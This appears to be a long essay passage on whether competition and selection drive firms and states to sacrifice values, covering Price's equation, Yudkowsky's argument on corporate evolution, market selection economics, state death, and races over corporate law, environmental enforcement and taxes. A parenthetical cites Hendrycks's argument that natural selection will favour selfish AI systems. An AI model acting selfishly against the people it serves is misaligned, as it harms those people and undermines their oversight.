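The equation is an accounting identity. After one round, each firm has *w* times its old share, and its conduct is *z* + Δ*z*, so the new average is *E*(*wz*) + *E*(*w*Δ*z*). Subtracting the old average, *E*(*z*), gives the change. Since the average of *w* is always 1, *E*(*wz*) − *E*(*z*) equals the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is the change due to selection. The other term, *E*(*w*Δ*z*), which biologists call transmission, covers everything else, including imitation and anticipation.

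In the example the covariance is 0.488 − 0.5, or −0.012. Suppose a fraction *m* of the careless firms turn careful during the first round, perhaps because a lawsuit has frightened them. The careless firms began with half the industry and have a relative growth of 1.024, so the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.024 × *m*. This cancels the selection term and holds the careful share at 50% if *m* is about 2.4%, or one careless firm in 42.

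If the same fraction of the other firms becomes careful in every round, the careful share settles at 21 times that fraction, so a 1% conversion rate leads to a 21% share. Above a rate of about 4.8%, careful firms eventually take over the industry despite growing more slowly. If both types instead grew equally fast but a tenth of the careful firms stopped being careful each round, the careful share would fall from 50% to 10% in about 15 rounds, three times as fast as under selection alone. Anticipation could cause the same fall in one round if enough managers reached the same conclusion at once.

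None of this predicts what a real industry will do. Some critics compare Price's equation to a footballer who says that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts that the equation makes no predictions but thinks it is useful because it defines selection exactly. Gardner also explains that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line fitted to growth against the trait, so selection requires variation. When half the firms are careful, the variance is 0.25, and the careful share falls by 1.2 points in a round. When a tenth are careful, the variance is 0.09, and the share falls by 0.4 points. A rule that forced every firm to test equally well would remove the variation, and therefore this kind of selection, however much testing cost.

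Because the two terms add up, one cannot infer selection from a trend. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulates a thousand singers over twenty generations in three ways. In the first, singers with simple songs attract more pupils. In the second, pupils choose their teachers at random but forget some of what they hear and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers with complicated songs attract more pupils, but the pupils forget so much that the songs become simpler anyway. The average song gets simpler at almost the same rate in all three.

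Something like the last case could happen among firms. Suppose the careful ones now grow by a factor of 1.05 each round and the careless by 1.00, but a tenth of the careful firms become careless each round because their managers keep hearing about one careless firm that got rich. Selection adds 1.2 points to the careful share and imitation takes away 5.1, so the share falls from 50% to 46.1%. An observer might well blame ruthless competition for the fall, even though the careful firms were growing faster.

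Copying can also change a population in a consistent direction without selection. Nettle describes experiments in which one person retells a story to the next along a chain. Every participant has exactly one successor, so there can be no selection, yet the stories change in consistent ways. Something similar may happen when firms copy each other. A manager can easily see a rival's prices and release dates but may not know about the months of testing behind them, so a firm that imitates a careful rival could end up with lower standards.

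### Whether corporations evolve

People often say that corporations evolve. Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, held that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that the amount of selection pressure matters. Natural selection builds complicated things like eyes by accumulating many small improvements, each of which must survive long enough for the next to build on it. A gene that gives a 3% advantage might need 768 generations to spread through a population. It lasts that long because organisms copy their DNA with only about one error per hundred million letters in each generation.

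Corporations have nothing comparable. They sometimes spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, who cannot be copied into the new one. If a company does not much resemble its great-great-grandparent, the effects of selection more than four generations back have disappeared. Yudkowsky thought that even with perfect copying, corporations would be at most ten generations into their evolution.

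He agreed that incompetent companies go bust, so the survivors are more competent on average. But he compared this to the night sky, where we are less likely to see stars that explode soon after they form. New stars do not inherit the durability of old ones, and nobody expects astronomers to find complex machinery inside a star that helps it burn longer.

Yudkowsky also put the argument in terms of information. A test that half the candidates fail supplies one bit, and picking one design out of about 10<sup>30</sup> takes a hundred bits. In his view, people supply the hundreds of bits in a complicated corporate practice by thinking about it, and bankruptcy adds only a handful more. In the example of the careful and careless firms, half were careless at the start, so competition would supply only one bit even if every firm ended up careless, and 45 rounds supply slightly less than that.

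His essay ends by listing seven conditions that together would allow selection to produce complex adaptations. Alexander's rats nearly meet all of them, while firms fall well short.

| Yudkowsky's condition | Alexander's rats | Business firms |
|---|---|---|
| They replicate | Yes | Occasionally, through spin-offs |
| Their characteristics vary substantially | Yes, some make art and some only forage | Yes |
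| Their reproduction varies substantially | Yes, once food is short | They differ greatly in growth, much less in offspring |
| Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated | Yes, as long as food is short | Only until laws, customers or technology change |
| Characteristics pass on accurately over many generations | Only if young rats keep to their parents' sect | Poorly |
| New members often make up much of the breeding population | Yes | Rarely in industries with a few large firms |
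| All this continues through many iterations | Yes | Not so far |

Poor inheritance matters even if firms have no offspring, because selection depends on growing firms staying the same type. Suppose that in every round one firm in twenty, careful or careless, switches type for reasons unrelated to competition, such as a new chief executive. With the original growth factors of 1.00 and 1.05, the careful share then settles at about 40% instead of dwindling towards zero.

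Several readers of the essay thought that Yudkowsky was looking for inheritance in the wrong place. One pointed out that companies pass on employees, documents and computer programs, often in large amounts and in digital form. Another cited the economist Eric Beinhocker, who holds that business plans evolve, rather than companies. Business plans are a better candidate because many companies can use the same one, but a third reader doubted that people copy such ideas accurately.

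Another problem is that a company may take its testing policy from three competitors, a consultant and a former regulator. Nettle repeats the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. According to *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, the usual form of Price's equation requires each member of the later population to trace back to exactly one member of the earlier one. Neither a start-up with no predecessor nor a policy with five meets this requirement. One can still observe such policies spreading, but it becomes unclear what their fitness would be.

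Good ideas may also spread slowly. When a commenter suggested that other firms were likely to copy a successful idea, another replied that W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted statistical quality control to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the 1980s, but few companies had adopted it. The first commenter then claimed only that firms could conceivably copy each other. If useful methods spread that slowly, harmful ones may too, though firms can probably stop doing something more easily than they can learn statistics.

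### When one round of selection is enough

The best reply to Yudkowsky in the comments accepted his conditions for complex structures but denied that important changes always need them. For example, tiny machines might copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If one machine loses the use of that circuit, its descendants will keep multiplying. This change requires only one broken part and a single step of selection, without anything complicated evolving.

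Yudkowsky had discussed preventing heritable errors in such machines by encrypting their building instructions, so that any change would turn the instructions to nonsense. That would protect against mutations in the instructions, but not against somebody building a few machines without a working circuit in the first place.

The commenter's other example came from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagined colonists spreading through space and using up everything they reach in order to travel further. Even if such colonists were very rare at the start and never became more sophisticated, they would still come to dominate the frontier.

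The effect depends on the size of the advantage. If one member of a population of a million starts a line that doubles every round while the number of others stays constant, that line will make up half of the total after 20 rounds. If it grows by 5% a round instead, this will take about 280 rounds. Self-copying machines might well have an advantage as large as the first, but a firm that skips some tests usually won't.

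The reply nevertheless applies to the Moloch argument, because the sacrifices in Alexander's stories are mostly simple. Disconnecting a filter requires none of the engineering needed to build it. A company can stop testing its products, pay its workers less or release something early without a long history of adaptation, and in most industries some company is already doing so. Selection then only has to sort among existing types.

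### Which versions of the claim need evolution

The ordinary version of claim (b), in which careless firms displace careful ones, therefore requires only winnowing. Both types must exist, carelessness must make firms grow faster, and not too many firms can change type in the meantime. Yudkowsky's argument does not refute this version. Hardin's worry about conscience also requires the trait to pass from parents to children for many generations, but it does not require anything new to evolve.

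Bostrom describes futures that look much more evolutionary and still depend mainly on winnowing. In one of them, people have copied their minds into computers and begin to buy in their mental skills, such as arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making, from specialised modules. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are like people who grow their own vegetables, and they gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. In the end there may be nobody left who is conscious. Engineers design the modules and the minds choose to buy them, so selection does not have to invent anything. It could also act much faster than it does on companies, because a copied mind is identical to the original and the population might double in days. (Other software can be copied exactly too, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems, though *The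 Selfish Machine* objects that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent planners direct it.)

Alexander's general account, in which competitors give up one value after another until nothing remains, falls somewhere in between. Inventors and managers supply each new opportunity, so rounds of selection can follow one another without any complex adaptation. But the account works only if the losses last. If firms that cut their testing in a hard year restore it when profits recover, they will start the next contest with something left to sacrifice. Competition alone does not explain why values would be easier to lose than to regain, so the account is incomplete without some other reason.

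Cumulative evolution is needed only for the much stronger claim that competition by itself has built intricate institutions well adapted to keeping the traps going. Firms do not reproduce accurately or often enough for blind selection to have done that. An industry may have an elaborate and effective defence against regulation, with friendly experts, model laws and campaign donations that support one another. The most likely explanation is that lobbyists planned most of it and copied the rest from other industries.

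## How strongly markets and states select

Careless firms displace careful ones only if selection works faster than firms change their behavior. Economists have argued about the strength of selection since the 1950s because their textbooks assume that firms maximize profit, while most managers don't calculate how to do so. One way to keep the assumption is the market selection hypothesis, which says that competition removes firms that don't act as profit maximizers would, so the survivors look like maximizers whatever their managers think they are doing. If the hypothesis is right, a firm that gives up profit to be careful will not last.

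Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this argument in a 1953 essay. He argued that firms behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products, much as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had calculated the angles. A player who couldn't get the same results would not be an expert. A manager may in fact go by habit or guesswork, but if his decisions happen to match what a maximizer would have done, the firm prospers and expands. If they don't, it loses resources and needs outside money to survive. Friedman thought the many successful uses of the assumption that firms maximize returns were even better evidence for it, though he admitted that this evidence was very hard to document.

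Alexander shares Friedman's premise but draws a much gloomier conclusion from it. One of Friedman's examples is the hypothesis that in a competitive industry, discrimination against workers of some race will not depend on employers' prejudices, because prejudice costs them money. Selection strong enough to ruin a generous sweatshop owner should also ruin a bigoted one.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made the weaker claim that a firm needs only some profit to survive, so it has to outperform its actual rivals, not an ideal firm. Similarly, the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. A careful firm can therefore survive as long as its rivals are equally careful, or careless but badly run.

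Alchian also gave luck a large role. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a firm's survival for a hundred years does not prove good judgement unless one knows how many firms started out with it.

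### Why maximizers may not survive

Later economists tried to make the hypothesis precise and found that it often fails. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled firms that have good and bad years at random and fail when their capital runs out. Money left in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but each extra dollar earns less than the one before, and the owners would rather have it now than later. The most profitable policy is therefore to let capital grow to a ceiling and pay out everything above it. But any firm that keeps to a ceiling will eventually have a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it.

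Suppose a firm makes $1 million in 60% of years and loses $1 million in the others. Its owner takes out any reserves above a ceiling, and the most profitable ceiling is $5 million. If the firm starts with that amount, it will last 74 years on average and is certain to fail eventually. If the owner instead takes out a steady $100,000 a year, half of the average earnings, and lets the rest build up, the firm has about a one in three chance of failing and otherwise lasts forever.

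Investors may well fund the second owner if the firm is productive enough to pay them the going rate of return. If ten firms of each type start every year, the number of maximizers levels off at about 740, while the number of cautious firms keeps growing by six or seven a year. In the very long run, almost none of the surviving firms are maximizers, which is the opposite of what Friedman expected. But the cautious firms would need about 1,100 years to outnumber the maximizers ten to one, so the result is more useful as an objection to Friedman's logic than as a prediction of which firms will be in business next decade. Dutta and Radner also find that investors would fund only maximizers if others could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

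Investors themselves face selection, since those who invest well have more to invest next time. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews research on this, including a 1992 result by Blume and Easley. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and investors can buy one asset that pays out on heads and another that pays out on tails. Ann puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails, while Bob puts 80% on heads and 20% on tails. They pay the same prices, so prices don't affect the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's. Each head multiplies that ratio by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2. After six heads and four tails, the ratio has grown by a factor of 0.75<sup>6</sup> × 2<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.85.

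In the 1992 model, an investor who matches the true odds, as Ann does, and saves at least as large a share of their wealth as anyone else eventually owns everything, unless someone else does equally well. The market therefore selects against spending, even though spending is not irrational. If Ann spends a tenth of her wealth before each toss and Bob spends nothing, the ratio of her wealth to his after ten tosses is 0.99 times what it was, so her spending roughly cancels the gain from her better judgement. If she spends more, she falls further behind.

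The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe that firms maximize profit, economists should model selection itself. Blume and Easley did this in 2002. In their model, as some firms grow, prices change, and so does the ranking of firms by profit. The process need not settle down, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

When there are only a few firms, one of them may survive by hurting the others. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989), calls this "spiteful" behaviour. Suppose two firms each have overheads of $10 million a year and no other costs, and the price in dollars is 12 minus their combined annual sales in millions of units. If each sells 4 million, the price is $4 and each makes a profit of $6 million. Neither can do better by changing only its own output. If one of them sells 6 million instead,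 the price falls to $2. Its own profit drops to $2 million, but its rival now loses $2 million a year and will have to close if the losses continue.

These models suggest that markets select for several things besides efficiency, including large reserves, a willingness to save and the power to hurt rivals. Some of these could help a careful firm. A company with a lot of cash and a patient owner can afford more testing than a more efficient one that pays out everything it earns.

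### Weak plants that stay open

Competition does not remove weak producers quickly enough to make plants in the same industry about equally productive. The economist Chad Syverson compared plants within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries by total factor productivity, which is how much they produce from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs.

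The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) provides newer figures for 86 manufacturing industries. The table shows how many times as productive, in the average industry, a plant at the 75th percentile was as one at the 25th.

| Measure | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, counting all plants equally | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Output per hour, giving more weight to plants with more hours of work | 2.1 | 2.6 |
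| Total factor productivity, counting all plants equally | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Total factor productivity, giving more weight to plants with more inputs | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The figures fluctuate from year to year, partly because the sample of plants changes, but 34 years of competition clearly did not close the gap. New weak plants may have replaced those that closed, so this doesn't prove that the same ones stayed open throughout.

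These statistics also measure output by revenue, so a plant that charges more looks more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), avoided this problem by studying simple products, such as ice, concrete and plywood, for which they had both quantities and prices. The technically efficient plants tended to charge less, so earlier studies had understated their advantage. Both efficiency and strong demand helped a plant survive. Survival therefore depends on profitability, and a wasteful plant with loyal customers may outlast a more efficient one.

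Customers may stay with a supplier simply because switching is expensive. Ice, for example, is much the same everywhere, but transport costs keep buyers from moving freely between suppliers (Syverson 2004). Governments can also make selection stronger or weaker. In *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues studied Colombia's trade reform, which changed tariffs more in some sectors than in others. Where foreign competition increased more, a plant's productivity had a larger effect on whether it closed.

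Badly managed firms also survive. In a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers question managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany about 18 practices, such as how they set targets and dealt with poor performers. Firms that scored higher on these practices were more productive and more likely to survive, so there was some selection. But they also found a long tail of very badly managed firms, especially where competition was weak or where control of a family firm had passed to the eldest son.

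*What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 US plants and found that differences in management accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. About 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. Bankruptcy cannot select among those plants, because it applies to the whole firm.

An experiment near Mumbai helps explain why bad management practices last. Bloom and other economists gave textile firms free advice from consultants, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners had not known about the recommended practices or had not believed they would be profitable. Well-run firms had not taken over the market, partly because owners trusted only relatives to run their plants. The number of male family members predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

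### How often businesses close

Only about a third of the US establishments (individual workplaces) that opened in 2013 were still operating in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024). A steady loss of 10% a year would produce the same result, but actual losses were heavier in the early years.

The strength of selection depends on how much a business's conduct affects its chance of closing. Suppose 11% of careful businesses and 9% of careless ones close each year. If the two groups start out equal in number and no business enters or changes type, careful businesses will make up 44% of the total after ten years. Most closures in this example are unrelated to carefulness. In mining and oil and gas extraction, the share of the 2013 cohort still operating fell by 15.3 percentage points between 2015 and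 2016. Oil prices had collapsed, which presumably hurt both well-run and badly run drillers.

Markets can also select quickly without any firm closing. Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and about 3% in 2013. The company still exists, but its choices now have little effect on phone buyers. The slow decline of weak manufacturing plants is therefore a poor guide to the speed of selection in markets where customers can switch easily and a new product makes the old one obsolete.

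### Why states rarely die

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz applied the same reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states, so those that fail to look after themselves fall behind or invite attack. The others copy what works, particularly the weapons of the strongest. But Waltz did not think many states would disappear. He wrote that he would bet on states, "perhaps even on Uganda", to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM. The states he listed included the Soviet Union, which broke up twelve years later without being conquered.

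Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), counted 207 states that had existed since 1816. Of these, 66 had died, 50 of them violently, but violent deaths became very rare after 1945. The clearest cases since then are South Vietnam, which North Vietnam took over in 1975, and Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in 1990 and lost within seven months. With an average of perhaps 150 states, two violent deaths in about 80 years means that each state had a yearly risk of one in 6,000. For American workplaces that opened in 2013, the yearly risk of closing was about one in ten.

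Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted after the Second World War. Powerful states may still defy it, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even before 1945, conquest may not have selected for good policy. Fazal found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to die, and a government can't change where its country is.

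States can lose ground to rivals without ceasing to exist. If one economy grows two percentage points a year faster than another, it doubles in size relative to the other in about 35 years. But the policies that make a country rich may differ from those that make it militarily powerful, so faster growth does not clearly favour states that make the sacrifices in Alexander's account of arms races.

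### Pressure on those who survive

A low death rate does not by itself show that competition is mild. Waltz could reply that few states die because nearly all of them have armed themselves. A better test is whether states and firms survive when they don't conform to competitive pressure. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still exists, with help from a treaty under which other American states promised to defend it. Many badly managed firms also last for decades.

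When established firms or states converge on a practice within a few years, and few of them have closed or shrunk much, selection is unlikely to be the main cause. Most of the pressure must then work through imitation and anticipation, as it did in Japan after Perry's visit. That pressure can still be severe, but it leaves more room for choice, since better evidence may change people's minds about what they have to do.

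The claim "if we are careful, we will go under" is therefore a prediction that needs evidence. A careful firm might lose some profit, or a point of market share each year, and have a long time to find allies or argue for a common rule. In a market like Nokia's, it might have only a few years. Managers in the first situation have an obvious reason to say they are in the second, because it makes their choices look necessary.

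## What holds a race to the bottom back

Competition has not stripped away everything people value, partly because selection is slow. Four restraints have also held it back, though Alexander thinks technology is eroding them: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. He thinks only coordination might offer a long-term solution, and he isn't very hopeful about it.

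### Four restraints on a coffee plantation

Alexander imagines an Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans and must compete with other plantations to survive. He uses the example to explain one restraint, the need to satisfy people, but the others apply to the plantation too.

When coffee prices are high, a plantation owner can pay good wages or leave some forest standing without risking bankruptcy. Alexander compares such periods to the arrival of a whale carcass on the sea floor, where the animals that find it have plenty to eat until they multiply. High prices likewise attract new growers. Vietnam's coffee harvest grew about tenfold in the 1990s, and by 2001 coffee was cheaper, after inflation, than it had been for decades.

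Workers' physical limits make some cruelty unprofitable. An exhausted coffee picker harvests less, so even an owner who cares only about money has to let workers eat and sleep. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who wrote that ancient slaveholders often paid their slaves or let them buy their freedom, because whipping is a poor way to get skilled work out of someone. This protection ends when a machine can do the job, as machines already do for much of the coffee harvest on flat land in Brazil.

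The plantation also has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. Alexander thinks these constraints are why capitalist democracies have done so well, but he stresses how easily they can fail. Customers can't object to a poisonous pesticide they know nothing about. If a baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, the owner can cut wages. And if the plantation destroys the habitat of a rare bird, the people who buy and pick the coffee may not care. He thinks elections have the same weakness. Politicians keep prison terms long, even where shorter ones would be better policy, because one crime by someone they released could end their careers.

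Coordination can fill some of these gaps. A government can ban the pesticide, and growers can limit competition among themselves. From the 1960s, coffee-growing and coffee-buying countries used export quotas to hold up the price. In 1989 they failed to agree on new quotas, and prices roughly halved within months. The agreement had also been a cartel, so coffee drinkers gained when prices fell. Whoever enforces such rules has incentives too, as the King of the Lake did. Real monarchs have to keep their generals and officials loyal, although Alexander suggests that a monarch escapes such incentives by having already won every competition.

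### Why competition is seldom perfect

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers Alexander's list of restraints incomplete. His *Moloch Hasn't Won* goes through the fourteen examples and points out that most turn out better than the theory suggests. Employers often pay more than the minimum wage, most military budgets stay at a modest share of the economy, and scientists have begun to fix their statistics. Competition is perfect, in the economist's sense, only if there are many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry, full information and no transport costs. The sequel, *Perfect Competition*, argues that real competition must be imperfect, because perfect competition would destroy everything except what the competitors compete on, and much of value remains.

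The premise is too strong because buyers gain from the lower prices that perfect competition brings, as the customers of the two rival shops did, even though owners lose spare profit that they might have spent on something worthwhile. Mowshowitz is still right that few markets are close to perfectly competitive and that the traps Alexander describes rarely reach their endpoint.

Mowshowitz notes, as evidence that arms races stay within bounds, that the United States had long complained about how little its allies spent on defence. But most of those allies raised their budgets after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in June 2025 NATO set a target of 5% of GDP by 2035, so low spending in one period doesn't mean that spending will stay low. He limits his argument to the near term and accepts that it would fail against an extremely capable AI.

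Alexander returned to the subject in *Studies On Slack* (2020), using Mowshowitz's word for freedom from competitive pressure. He imagines blind animals that could evolve an eye in three steps. Each step makes an animal need 1% more food and brings no benefit until all three are complete. If the least fit animals always die, those with one part of an eye die too, and the species stays blind. If survival depends more on luck, some of them survive and have descendants that acquire the other parts. The strongest competitors may therefore come from places where competition was fairly weak. Alexander's business examples include Toyota, which learned to make cars while Japanese tariffs protected it and later outsold American companies, and Bell Labs, which invented the transistor while its parent company had a telephone monopoly.

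An animal can't give itself slack, because if it relaxes while its rivals keep competing, it loses. Alexander's solution requires two layers of competition, so that competition between groups limits competition within them. Any cell in a body could gain by multiplying freely, but a body that allows this dies of cancer, so evolution has favoured bodies that limit their cells' growth. Similarly, universities compete for reputation and may offer tenure so that their researchers can attempt something difficult. Foxes have no shared rules to limit their breeding, so they breed until they run out of rabbits and starve.

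This works only if the outer layer selects strongly enough to favour good rules, and selection among firms and states is often weak. The world as a whole also has no outer layer, so humanity can't learn from a more successful neighbour the way a country with bad rules can. One of Alexander's readers raised the simpler objection that a researcher with a secure job might spend the day playing video games. Whether people use slack to do better depends on what they care about.

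### The competition for company charters

The phrase "race to the bottom" usually refers to governments that compete for business, and American company law has one of the longest records of such competition. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it operates. That state collects a fee, and its law governs relations between the company's managers and shareholders.

States once capped the size of companies and limited what they could do. In his dissent in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933), a case about Florida's tax on chain stores, Justice Louis Brandeis described how those limits disappeared. New York capped a company's capital at $2 million until 1881, then at $5 million until 1890, when it dropped the cap because companies were leaving for New Jersey. In 1892, its governor approved a special charter for General Electric to keep it from leaving too. New Jersey still chartered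 1,336 companies in the first seven months of 1899, with total authorized capital of more than $2 billion, and New York loosened its law again in 1901. Brandeis called this a race "not of diligence but of laxity". He thought the large industrial states still believed in their limits but had come to see them as futile.

Some states were slow to lower their standards. Michigan kept its cap until 1921 and Missouri until 1927. But the leading state had little room to raise its standards. When New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, companies moved to Delaware, which has led ever since.

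In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders, and called the result a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked how investors would react. If a state let managers cheat their shareholders, companies incorporated there would have lower share prices and find it harder to raise money. They might fail or be taken over, and the managers would lose their jobs. Managers would therefore choose a state whose law investors liked.

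Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, defends Winter's side. She reviews eight event studies, which compare a company's share price after it announces a move to another state with the price expected without the announcement. All eight found a gain, though not always a statistically significant one, and the average was 1.28%. Robert Daines found that Delaware companies were worth 5% more than similar companies elsewhere, relative to the cost of replacing their assets. Guhan Subramanian later estimated the difference at 2.8% and found no significant difference in the last years of his sample, which ended in 2000.

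Companies may move when they have promising plans, so investors may be welcoming the plans rather than the move itself. Romano tested this by grouping moves by the plans that came with them, and found no significant difference in the gains. Another critic, Lucian Bebchuk, argued that a package of laws can be good overall and still contain harmful rules. Both sides agree that states passed bad laws to protect managers from takeovers, though investors had some power even here. When Pennsylvania passed an especially harsh law, share prices fell, and shareholders pressed most of the state's public companies to opt out of it. Hardly any other states copied the law.

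But share prices can't show whether Brandeis was right that giant companies concentrated power, turned independent tradesmen into clerks and drained smaller towns. Romano holds that company law has no significant effects on outsiders, which Brandeis denied. Competition could have served shareholders, as Winter argues, and still have harmed other people.

The contest has recently intensified. In *The race for corporate America*, Anderson (2026) counts 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas by the middle of 2026, against 36 in all of 2025. Nevada, which gives directors the broadest protection from lawsuits, is the leading destination for companies leaving Delaware, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is "DExit" real?* (2026). Nevada also charges less. TripAdvisor told its shareholders that it paid Delaware about $250,725 a year and would pay Nevada $500, according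 to the same forum's *DExit*.

In March 2025 Delaware passed SB 21, which made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals in which directors or controlling owners have a personal interest. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026, according to The Legal 500's *“DExit” in Review*. Delaware was still attracting far more companies than it lost (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Like Japan after Perry's visit, it seems to have changed course mainly because of what it feared would happen.

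Investors don't seem to mind much. In the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026), share prices fell by an average of 0.22% after 47 recent announcements, with a standard deviation of 2.86%. If these companies were a random sample, the true average effect could be from about −1.1% to +0.6%. This estimate is too imprecise to show harm, but it gives no sign of the gains found in Romano's older studies.

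Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that Delaware's main competitor in corporate law is the federal government, which can take over any issue that becomes important enough. If so, even the race among states for corporate charters takes place under an authority that can overrule them.

### Environmental enforcement

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, found that US states followed the states they competed with for investment toward both stricter and more lenient enforcement of environmental laws. The data covered state enforcement of federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. If the states had been racing to the bottom, they would have followed their competitors only when those competitors became more lenient.

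| | When competitors are more lenient | When competitors are stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | The state relaxes enforcement | It does not respond |
| Race to the top | It does not respond | The state tightens enforcement |
| Konisky's finding for 1985–2000 | The state relaxes enforcement | The state tightens enforcement |

Other studies found conflicting patterns. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that states adjusted their surface mining enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was weaker. Fredriksson and Millimet found something closer to a race to the top in what manufacturers spent on controlling pollution. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, tried to explain the mixed results by testing whether some states were more vulnerable than others.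 States with small economies were somewhat more responsive to their competitors, but states with slow growth, mobile industries or heavy pollution did not behave as the theory predicted.

Konisky and Woods's later joint study, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of surface-mining and air-pollution enforcement and did find the lopsided pattern, which in mining was stronger under Republican presidents. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods 2021) also found that economic competition helped to spread state laws that forbid environmental agencies to set stricter limits than federal law requires. The best evidence now supports a race to the bottom in these areas, which it did not in 2007.

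Competition among states weakened the enforcement of air pollution rules, but total US emissions of six common air pollutants still fell by more than 70% between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew severalfold. Congress had set national standards that states could enforce laxly but could not repeal, and the rules were becoming much stricter.

### Company taxes

Company tax rates are the clearest case of a fall. According to the Tax Foundation, the worldwide average fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 23.5% in 2024, mostly before 2010. A government that cuts its rate may attract factories, but it may also attract profits that companies earned elsewhere and moved on paper.

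In the countries the OECD tracks, company tax revenue rose from about 2.6% of GDP in 2000 to just over 3% in 2019, even though tax rates fell. Over that period, governments closed some exemptions and profits grew. Not every government kept cutting its rate. Britain lowered its main rate in stages from 52% in the early 1980s to 19% in 2017, then raised it to 25% in 2023 because it needed the money and evidently thought most companies would stay.

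In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a subsidiary earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays $5 million there, and its parent company's home country collects another $10 million. If the home country won't, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country then has little reason to keep its rate low, because the group will pay $15 million anyway and another country will get the difference. Some profits are exempt, depending on how many staff and buildings the group has in the low-tax country. The minimum tax solves the problem by changing the payoffs, as the prisoner's dilemma requires, and it doesn't need every country to take part.

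The global minimum tax does need large countries to tolerate it. The United States never adopted the rules, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In January 2026, nearly 150 countries accepted a compromise that exempts groups with American parent companies from the main cross-border charges, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Those taxes are weaker in one respect, since a group can offset low taxes in one country against high taxes in another. Despite this large gap, countries can still collect 15% on profits within their borders, and dozens do. Governments can also keep competing through subsidies, which the rules treat more favorably than low tax rates.

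### When competition raises standards

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a pull toward stricter rules, which he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cars that met the limits. They then had less to fear from strict rules elsewhere, and some had reason to want them. German carmakers that already sold to California supported tighter European standards, which were harder for their French and Italian rivals to meet. Congress brought national limits up to California's in 1990.

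Anu Bradford, a law professor, later described a similar "Brussels effect". When the European Union required phones to have a common charging port, Apple changed its iPhones everywhere rather than make two versions. Bradford thinks this happens only when the market is large, the regulator is capable and wants strict rules, companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere, and the rules apply to something that can't easily move away.

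This last condition helps explain the different outcomes. A company can escape Delaware's law by filing papers in Nevada, and can often move its profits as easily, but it cannot move European consumers to a country with weaker rules. Governments therefore have much more power when they regulate what people buy than when they regulate the companies based in their territory.

The upward pull on standards can also fail. California needs federal permission to set its own limits on car exhaust, and in June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled the permission for its newest rules. California sued. Even without such reversals, the pull depends on having consumers that companies want to sell to.

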